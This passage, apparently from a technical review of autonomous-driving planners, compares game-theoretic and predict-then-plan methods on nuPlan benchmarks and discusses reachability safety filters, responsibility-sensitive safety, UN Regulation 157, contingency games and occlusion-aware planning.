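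The order of the updates mattered much more. Distelzweig and colleagues found that when the car updated last, it behaved more like a predict-then-plan system and scored much lower. The other vehicles had already adjusted before the car had settled on one of its options, and it had to fit in around them. When the car updates first, the others adapt to it, so BIBeR's success depends partly on the car acting like a leader, even though the method is meant to approximate a Nash equilibrium.

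One might expect a joint forecaster, which predicts all the vehicles together, to suit a game better than LAformer's separate forecasts. It made BIBeR worse on every set of scenes tested:

| Scenes (rule-based traffic) | Separate forecasts | Joint forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 89.79 | 81.85 |
| Test14-random | 90.92 | 82.27 |
| Test14-hard | 79.57 | 70.92 |
| interPlan | 55.59 | 49.37 |

Distelzweig and colleagues explain that a joint forecast already fixes how the vehicles will interact. If it predicts that the motorway driver will hold speed while the ramp car drops back, the game is unlikely to reach the solution in which the driver eases off and the ramp car goes first. Separate forecasts leave both possibilities open, so solving the game can produce either one.

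This explanation makes sense, but if it were right, the loss should be biggest where interaction matters most. The joint forecaster lowered BIBeR's score by 7.9 points on routine Val14 scenes and by only 6.2 on interPlan, where interaction matters more. The two forecasters are different networks, so the joint one may just have predicted less accurately.

### Better forecasts or more options?

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, tested how much several planners gain from better forecasts. They gave each planner perfect forecasts, and then none. In reactive traffic, a perfect forecast contains the other vehicles' actual responses to the car's plan, which the researchers obtained by running the car-following rule in advance.

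They tested DTPP, the tree planner described earlier, and DIPP, which takes a network's first plan and improves it around the forecasts. One version of DIPP uses GameFormer's network with only its level-0 round, and the other uses all of its level-k rounds. The scores are for rule-based traffic:

| Planner | Scenes | Own forecasts | Perfect forecasts | No forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | Val14 | 68.23 | 64.04 | 54.81 |
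| DTPP | interPlan | 37.27 | 25.12 | 21.72 |
| DIPP, level 0 only | Val14 | 77.65 | 79.02 | 56.86 |
| DIPP, level 0 only | interPlan | 21.25 | 12.90 | 13.07 |
| DIPP, all levels | Val14 | 80.95 | 81.15 | 51.14 |
| DIPP, all levels | interPlan | 21.26 | 19.00 | 13.19 |

Having some forecast clearly helps, but making it perfect added at most 1.4 points on Val14 and lowered every score on interPlan. DTPP probably lost points because it learned its cost function alongside its own imperfect forecasts, and perfect forecasts differ from what it was trained on. Perfect forecasts did help it avoid collisions on interPlan, but it lost more on other parts of the score.

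These results weaken the case for game-based planning as well as for forecasting, because an equilibrium is one way to estimate how others will respond to the car's plan. If a planner gains nothing from knowing the true response, it is unlikely to gain much from an estimate of it. However, rule-based vehicles ignore a car in the next lane, so the test involved little mutual adjustment that a perfect forecast could capture.

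The two versions of DIPP also test level-k reasoning fairly directly. Adding GameFormer's later rounds raised the score by 3.3 points on routine scenes and by 0.01 on interPlan, where drivers' reactions ought to matter more. GameFormer's network without DIPP's optimisation scored 35 on Val14, so most of the combined planner's performance there comes from the optimisation.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) is more favourable to forecasts. In its experiments, correcting a driving model's internal predictions about nearby vehicles usually led the model to change its route or speed sensibly. It also reports that in near-collisions, the models attended to the critical vehicle too late. So whether better forecasts help depends on the planner and on whether it uses them in time.

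A longer list of motions made a bigger difference, but only when it included new kinds of manoeuvre. PDM-Closed, which can't change lanes, scored 41.88 on interPlan with 15 motions and 42.96 with 60. SPDM, which adds lane changes, rose from 42.00 to 63.66. On Val14, the extra motions lowered SPDM's score by less than a point.

In rule-based lane changes, the older planner PDM-Closed scored 61.55, SPDM 84.07 and BIBeR-CV 84.53, so almost all of the improvement came from the list. With learned traffic, the list and SPDM's other changes added 9.3 points to PDM-Closed's score, and BIBeR added another 6.6.

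On the full interPlan set, it isn't clear that the game helps. BIBeR-CV scored 60.05 with 28 motions, while *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* reports 59.07 for SPDM with 30. BIBeR without the filter scored 55.59 with 128 motions, well below SPDM's 63.66 with 60. Both papers report the same score for PDM-Closed on this set, so the comparison is reasonable, though not as good as a direct one.

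### Changing the traffic changes the ranking

The traffic in a simulator can matter more than the difference between two planners. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, tested 14 planners and baselines in rule-based traffic and in traffic controlled by SMART. Rule-based vehicles don't react to a car moving in from the next lane until it is in front of them, and then they may brake too hard. SMART's vehicles react across lanes and make manoeuvres of their own. Nearly all the overall scores fell with SMART, but some planners did better in lane changes and turns, where the rule-based vehicles' failure to react had hurt their performance.

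Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, made the same kind of comparison with a different learned traffic model and got a different ranking. These are scores on Test14-hard. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner are neural networks that imitate recorded driving.

| Traffic | PDM-Closed | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner | Recorded human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, Peng and colleagues | 75 | 60 | 69 | 69 |
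| nuPlan-R | 67 | 73 | 76 | 86 |
| Rule-based, Hagedorn and colleagues | 76 | 59 | 68 | 69 |
| SMART | 74 | 58 | 63 | 64 |

The two papers agree closely about rule-based traffic, but PDM-Closed stays well ahead of the two imitators with SMART and falls behind both with nuPlan-R. Peng and colleagues conclude that learned planners show their strengths in realistic traffic. The design of their traffic suggests another explanation, because only the vehicles that interact most with the tested car react to it, while the rest replay the recording. A planner that imitates the recorded driver will fit into this traffic more easily. Consistent with this, the recorded driver's own score rises by 17 points.

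SMART has its own weaknesses as a substitute for human drivers. Hagedorn and colleagues always used its most likely prediction, so a simulated driver can't hesitate in one run and go in the next. SMART also learned from recordings, so its vehicles may open a gap for any car that edges over, even if cars in real traffic usually edged over after a gap had opened. That behaviour would favour a planner that expects others to yield, such as BIBeR.

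The lane-change scenes show how planners perform as traffic gets denser. Each cell gives the score with rule-based traffic, then the score with SMART. Each score comes from ten scenes.

| Planner | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following rule | 63 → 59 | 62 → 58 | 63 → 53 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| GameFormer | 16 → 30 | 47 → 47 | 28 → 37 |
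| DTPP | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |

The car-following rule, which never changes lanes, scored highest of the 13 planners in heavy SMART traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues note that safe lane changes were often impossible in these scenes, and that rule-based planners did better because they didn't attempt them. But this also means that a car that never leaves its lane can score more than 50 points on a test of lane changing. GameFormer improved with the switch to SMART in both light and heavy traffic, as a planner that models interaction should, but its scores were still low.

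*CaRL* (2025) describes a planner that doesn't model driving as a game. It learned by reinforcement learning, using simple rewards and 500 million samples of simulated driving in nuPlan. In SMART traffic, CaRL scored 90 on Val14 and 82 on Test14-hard, while BIBeR scored 87 and 76. In lane changes, BIBeR scored 70 and CaRL averaged 49. The papers on these two planners don't compare them directly, but Distelzweig and Hagedorn's groups got nearly identical SMART scores for PDM-Closed, which suggests that their results are comparable. So BIBeR seems better at lane changes, but a planner without an equilibrium can do better on difficult scenes in general.

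### Ramps, roundabouts and unsignalled intersections

None of these studies fairly compares the two approaches at a ramp merge, a roundabout or an unsignalled intersection. The lane-change scenes come closest to a merge, but a driver who misses a lane change can usually carry on and perhaps take a different route, whereas a ramp ends. Scoring that gives a car half marks for staying in its lane would therefore be a poor way to judge merging. The ALGAMES test includes a ramp, but the forecast used for comparison is weak, and the other cars appear to follow the same game that the planner assumes.

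At roundabouts, Jamgochian and colleagues tested only one alternative that didn't use a game, their car-following rule, and all the cars in each test used the same method. Tian and colleagues tested their level-k planner against human opponents, but they didn't test a predict-then-plan system against the same people. *ROSA-RL* (2026) studies forecasts at roundabouts more closely, for a system that advises drivers on their approach speed. Forecasting whether space would be occupied produced fewer false alarms than forecasting whole trajectories, and a learned policy could also take the forecast's uncertainty into account. The paper compares kinds of forecast and ways of using them, so it doesn't show whether planning by equilibrium would have done better.

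*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* tests planners at unsignalled intersections against a kind of opponent that most game studies leave out. In some runs, the other car holds a constant speed whatever the tested car does, and in others it brakes unexpectedly. However, the study compares a Nash planner only with a Stackelberg planner and doesn't test one that predicts first. Shu and colleagues tested their bus among real road users at an intersection, but did not compare its planner with another.

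## What keeps the car safe when others do not play the equilibrium?

In an equilibrium, each driver does part of what is needed to avoid a collision and relies on the other to do the rest. A driver who is looking at a phone, or who has decided not to give way, does not do their part. This can happen even when both drivers agree about who should go first, so it is a separate problem from drivers expecting different equilibria.

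In the two-car merge, A accelerates and B brakes, each at 0.46 metres per second squared, and A arrives 9.4 metres ahead of B. If the cars are 4.5 metres long, the gap between them is 4.9 metres. If B holds its speed instead, A arrives only 5.7 metres ahead, and the gap shrinks to 1.2 metres.

Replanning helps only if A notices in time. If A realises after two seconds that B isn't braking, it can restore the 9.4-metre lead by accelerating at 2.3 metres per second squared. After three seconds it would need 7.9, which is more than an ordinary car can manage. The problem remains even with a heavier penalty for contact, like the one that stopped the crashes in the Washington simulations, because both computed drivers adjust more but A still makes only half of the total adjustment.

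### Planning against an opponent

A car can avoid relying on the other driver by treating the encounter as a zero-sum game in which the other driver tries to cause a collision and the car tries to prevent one, much as in Isaacs's pursuit games. Hardly any driver wants to crash, but a car that can escape a perfect attacker can also escape a distracted driver at the wheel of the attacker's vehicle.

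Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance between the two cars, which is zero or negative if they touch. The value of the game is the smallest distance that will occur if both sides play perfectly:

$$V(x) = \max_u \min_d \min_t \ell(x(t)),$$

where $u$ stands for the car's controls and $d$ for the other driver's. If $V$ is positive, the car can avoid a collision whatever the other driver does. The states in which $V$ is zero or negative form the avoid set, where a determined attacker can force one.

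The Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation determines $V$:

$$\min\Big\{\ell(x) - V,\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\} = 0.$$

The first part caps $V$ at the present distance, since the smallest distance from now on can't be larger than the distance now. The second part describes perfect play, in which the car chooses the control that raises $V$ most and the attacker chooses the one that lowers it most. A program works backwards from the collision states to find every state that can lead to them.

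If two cars in one lane can both brake at 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop, and a car ahead of it travelling at 15 metres per second needs 14.1 metres. If the gap between them is less than the difference, 10.9 metres, the driver in front can force a collision by braking fully. With a larger gap, the car behind can avoid a collision if it also brakes fully at the same instant.

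A simpler method keeps the autonomous car out of every place the other car could reach. If the other car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its acceleration can range from −8 to 4 metres per second squared, it could be anywhere in a 53-metre stretch three seconds later. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) explain that the game is less restrictive because the autonomous car can react to the other driver. It needs a way to avoid each manoeuvre the other driver might make, but not a single path that avoids them all.

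The game is still too cautious for dense traffic. In Leung and colleagues' model, two cars side by side at 8 metres per second have a value of about 0.5, which means a determined attacker could get within about half a metre of the other car. A car that required a larger margin couldn't drive beside another. In a queue of merging traffic, another driver is nearly always close enough to swerve into the car or brake in front of it.

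As a compromise, a planner can treat other drivers as adversaries only in the first part of its horizon and as cooperative after that. Chiu and colleagues proposed this in 2021, according to Zhang and Luo's *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Autonomous Driving Decision Making*. A defensive driver similarly prepares for another driver's moment of distraction, but not for a sustained attempt to crash.

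### Overriding the planner at the last moment

A safety filter leaves ordinary driving to another planner, which may well use a general-sum game, and intervenes only near the edge of the avoid set. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains why the filter waits: a controller taken directly from the zero-sum game never lets $V$ fall, so it resists getting closer to other road users even when there is plenty of room.

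Leung and colleagues' filter becomes active when $V$ drops to 0.05. From then on, the car may use only controls that keep $V$ from falling under the worst action the other driver could take:

$$\min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) \ge 0.$$

The car picks whichever of these controls keep it closest to its original plan. An older kind of filter ignores the plan and switches to the best escape.

Computing $V$ for seven state variables took about 70 hours on a coarse grid of ten million points, but the car then only looks values up, 100 times a second. Leung and colleagues tested the filter on a full-size car that had to swap lanes with a virtual car. A person drove the virtual car with a joystick and sometimes steered it carelessly into the real car's path. The filter was almost as safe as switching to the best escape, which made the car brake and swerve much harder, and the ride was almost as smooth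 as with no filter.

However, $V$ fell below zero with both filters, which in theory should not happen. The calculation allowed the car to change its steering angle instantly, but turning the wheels from one limit to the other takes about two seconds. In one run $V$ fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. A larger buffer would have given the steering time to respond, but a buffer above 0.5 would have blocked the lane swap with a cooperative driver, because the cars start side by side.

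Even the small buffer caused unnecessary swerves. In simulation, the other car could push the autonomous one out of its lane by driving slightly off-centre in its own lane. Without a separate constraint for the road edge, the autonomous car swerved off the road.

In *DualShield*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use $V$ in both the planner and the filter, so that the filter has less to correct. The planner refines random sequences of controls in steps, with a penalty for entering the avoid set. The filter then adjusts the control that the car is about to carry out. They simulated U-turns into traffic at quarter scale, with two oncoming cars that each yielded, ignored the autonomous car or accelerated to get there first. They set all the planners to predict constant velocity for the oncoming cars.

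| Planner | Completed the turn | Collided | Time to complete (s) | Computing time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of planner, with a distance penalty only | 90% | 10% | 4.3 | 0.41 |
| Conventional optimiser | 0% | 0% | – | 0.38 |
| Random sampling with a switching filter | 80% | 0% | 7.4 | 0.24 |
| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 | 0.78 |

The comparison between the first and last rows is fairly clean and suggests that a car can be safe with a poor forecast if it also accounts for what others could do. But the 100 trials were ten repeats of ten scenarios, so the 10% collision rate could come from a single scenario. DualShield is also about eight times too slow for real time, since each step of the plan lasts 0.1 seconds. Its guarantee is narrower than "adversarial" implies, because the calculation of $V$ covers only one second, the attackers can turn by at most 10 degrees per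 second, and the filter checks each attacker separately.

Tables of $V$ can't grow much beyond seven variables, so other researchers train neural networks to approximate it. *ConDR* (2026) does this for systems with up to 13 variables, and its filter takes over only when the learned value reaches zero. On a simulated quadrotor, the filter intervened in 1.4% of time steps, compared with 0.6% for an earlier network. Most of the paper's tests involve aircraft, so they provide little evidence of how often such a filter would interrupt a merge.

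### Assuming that others behave within reason

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, replaces the attacker with a driver who stays within stated limits. For two cars in one lane, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

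The safe following distance assumes that the car behind, at speed $v_r$, may accelerate at $a$ for a response time $\rho$ before braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and that the car in front, at speed $v_f$, brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. If both travel at 10 metres per second, with $\rho$ at 1 second, $a$ at 2 metres per second squared, $b_{\min}$ at 4 and $b_{\max}$ at 8, the distance is 22.8 metres. Halving the response time reduces it to 14.1 metres.

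*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only if the distances along and across the road are both too short. The car must then make a prescribed "proper response", such as braking. The rules therefore let a car drive beside another, on the assumption that the neighbour won't suddenly swerve. The zero-sum game doesn't allow that assumption, which is a large part of why it is harder to use in traffic.

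RSS does not stop a merging car from freezing, though. Even with the shorter distance of 14.1 metres in front and behind, a 4.5-metre car needs an opening of nearly 33 metres. The Washington drivers aim for 21 metres at this speed, so another driver still has to make room.

*ScenePilot* (2026) says there should be no accidents if everyone follows the RSS rules, and describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. If someone breaks the rules, the car may still crash, but by RSS standards it won't have caused the crash. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the criticism that RSS's assumptions may be too simple for mixed traffic. At a merge, for example, a distracted driver may take longer than $\rho$ to respond.

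### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads. It requires the system to obey local traffic rules and not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If the system can safely avoid a collision without causing another, it must do so, whoever is at fault.

The text adopted in 2020 is quite specific about a slower vehicle that cuts in. The system must avoid hitting it if the time to collision, when the vehicle enters the lane, is more than

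$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds of delay and then braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Like RSS, it limits how badly the other driver may behave before the system is excused.

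Under the regulation, a crash is preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same standard. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) turns this standard into a test by replaying a simulated crash with the other car's path fixed and a model of a careful driver in place of the tested system. If the driver model avoids the crash, the crash counts against the system. The test suits sudden cut-ins better than negotiations because the driver model only brakes and accelerates, and the other car can't react to it.

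Regulation 157 doesn't apply to roundabouts or unsignalled intersections, and a rule about preventable collisions doesn't determine how long a car should wait for a gap. In the United States, the regulator has dealt with this behaviour after the fact, through recalls such as Avride's.

### Keeping two plans open

Filters and safe distances deal with a driver who has already become dangerous. A contingency game prepares earlier, by allowing for several things the driver might want. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, give the car a separate plan for each possible intention $\theta$ but require all the plans to begin in the same way:

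$$\min \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, J(z_\theta) \quad\text{with the same controls for every } \theta \text{ until } t_b.$$

Here $b(\theta)$ is the probability of intention $\theta$, $z_\theta$ is everyone's motion if $\theta$ is the true intention, and $t_b$ is the branching time, when the car expects to know the true intention. For each intention, the other driver responds to the car's corresponding plan, so this is still a game.

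In a simplified two-car merge, suppose B is equally likely to brake at 0.46 or to hold its speed whatever A does, and A finds out after two seconds. A can plan for the cooperative B and correct later, choose a single plan for both cases, or use a contingency plan:

| A's plan | A's acceleration for the first 2 s (m/s²) | A's cost if B brakes | A's cost if B holds speed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
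| Expect B to brake, then correct | 0.57 | 0.20 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| One plan for both cases | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Contingency plan | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

With the contingency plan, A accelerates firmly at first, then either stops accelerating or continues at 0.59. A gives up a little if B cooperates but avoids most of the loss if B doesn't.

Peters and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a jaywalking pedestrian and of overtaking on a motorway. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, which all failed in fewer than 1% of runs. Contingency planning also did better on the car's objective than assuming that the uncertainty would last for the whole horizon. However, the simulated people followed the game's own solution for an intention on the car's list, and that list may not cover a driver who is asleep. The game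 also grows quickly as intentions are added, since three other drivers with two intentions each already give eight combinations.

Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. Schweppe and Schmuck's approximate solver averaged 0.04 seconds or less on a three-car ramp merge, even when planning 30 steps ahead. In their motorway simulation, a conventional planner with a short horizon pulled out in front of a faster car and forced it to brake, while the contingency planner with the same horizon stayed in its lane. They assumed that all other vehicles obey the traffic rules, so the simulation tests how the planner handles uncertainty about what drivers intend, but not whether it protects against a driver who breaks the rules.

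### Road users the car can't see

A car may also have to allow for a hidden road user who might not be there. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) models this road user as the pursuer in a two-stage zero-sum game. In the first stage, the pursuer can see the car but the car can't see the pursuer, so the car has to commit to a path without knowing what the pursuer is doing. In the second stage, the pursuer is in view and the car can react to its movements.

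The car compares two regions. The hidden set contains every place an unseen road user could have reached without coming into view. The danger zone contains every place from which that road user could force a collision even after the car has seen it. A path is safe if the two regions never overlap. Edging out to see past an obstruction can help because each newly visible stretch of road shrinks the hidden set.

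In one simulation, the car approached a T-intersection where parked trucks hid part of the oncoming lane. The speed limit for all vehicles was 15 metres per second. At that speed, the car needed 14 metres to stop when braking at its limit of 8 metres per second squared. In the first run, another vehicle appeared when the car could only just have stopped before the junction. The vehicle was outside the danger zone, so the car accelerated and crossed ahead of it. In the second run, the vehicle appeared earlier and crossing would have been unsafe. The car stopped, let it pass, crept forward and then crossed.

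The comparison planner avoided every place a hidden vehicle might reach over its whole planning horizon, and it always froze before the intersection. This is the frozen robot problem again, caused by traffic that may not be there. Zhang and Fisac's solution depends on the limits they assume for the car's braking and other drivers' speed. If the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, perhaps because the road is wet, it needs 28 metres to stop. A hidden driver who is speeding can also be closer than the hidden set allows. The method plans strategically around only one hidden road user at a time, and avoids every place the others might reach, as the comparison planner does.

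### Drivers who take advantage

A car that protects itself in these ways can encourage the behaviour it guards against. A driver who knows that the car will always adapt can act as a Stackelberg leader and leave the car to do most of the adjusting.

Drivers could exploit the safety filters on the road. If a driver can push Leung and colleagues' car out of its lane by staying slightly off-centre, drivers could learn to do it on purpose. In an example run from Yang and colleagues, DualShield let the first aggressive car pass and merged behind the second. When both cars were aggressive, it waited. These were the safe choices, but they also made accelerating at the car a reliable way to go first.

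The evidence that people would deliberately exploit autonomous cars is indirect. In some of Siebinga and colleagues' pairs, one person did most of the adjusting, but they were dealing with another person. Tian and colleagues suspected that people drove more aggressively than usual against their planner, but those people had nothing at stake. Neither result shows that drivers do this on public roads.

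Human drivers sometimes deter others by refusing to make room. Fisac and colleagues describe a driver trying to squeeze in ahead of another who is about to pass a truck. The driver being cut off can brake to make room, or accelerate early enough to close the gap and deter the other driver. An autonomous car can also try to close the gap, but if it has to avoid every preventable collision, as Regulation 157 requires of the systems it covers, a driver who persists knows that the car will eventually give way.

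The car can still hold its speed when it has priority and leave any evasion to the filter, instead of slowing at the first sign of pressure. A driver who is only testing the car then gains nothing unless willing to come very close. A smaller buffer means the driver must come even closer to make the car give way, but it leaves less time for the brakes and steering to respond if the driver doesn't back down.
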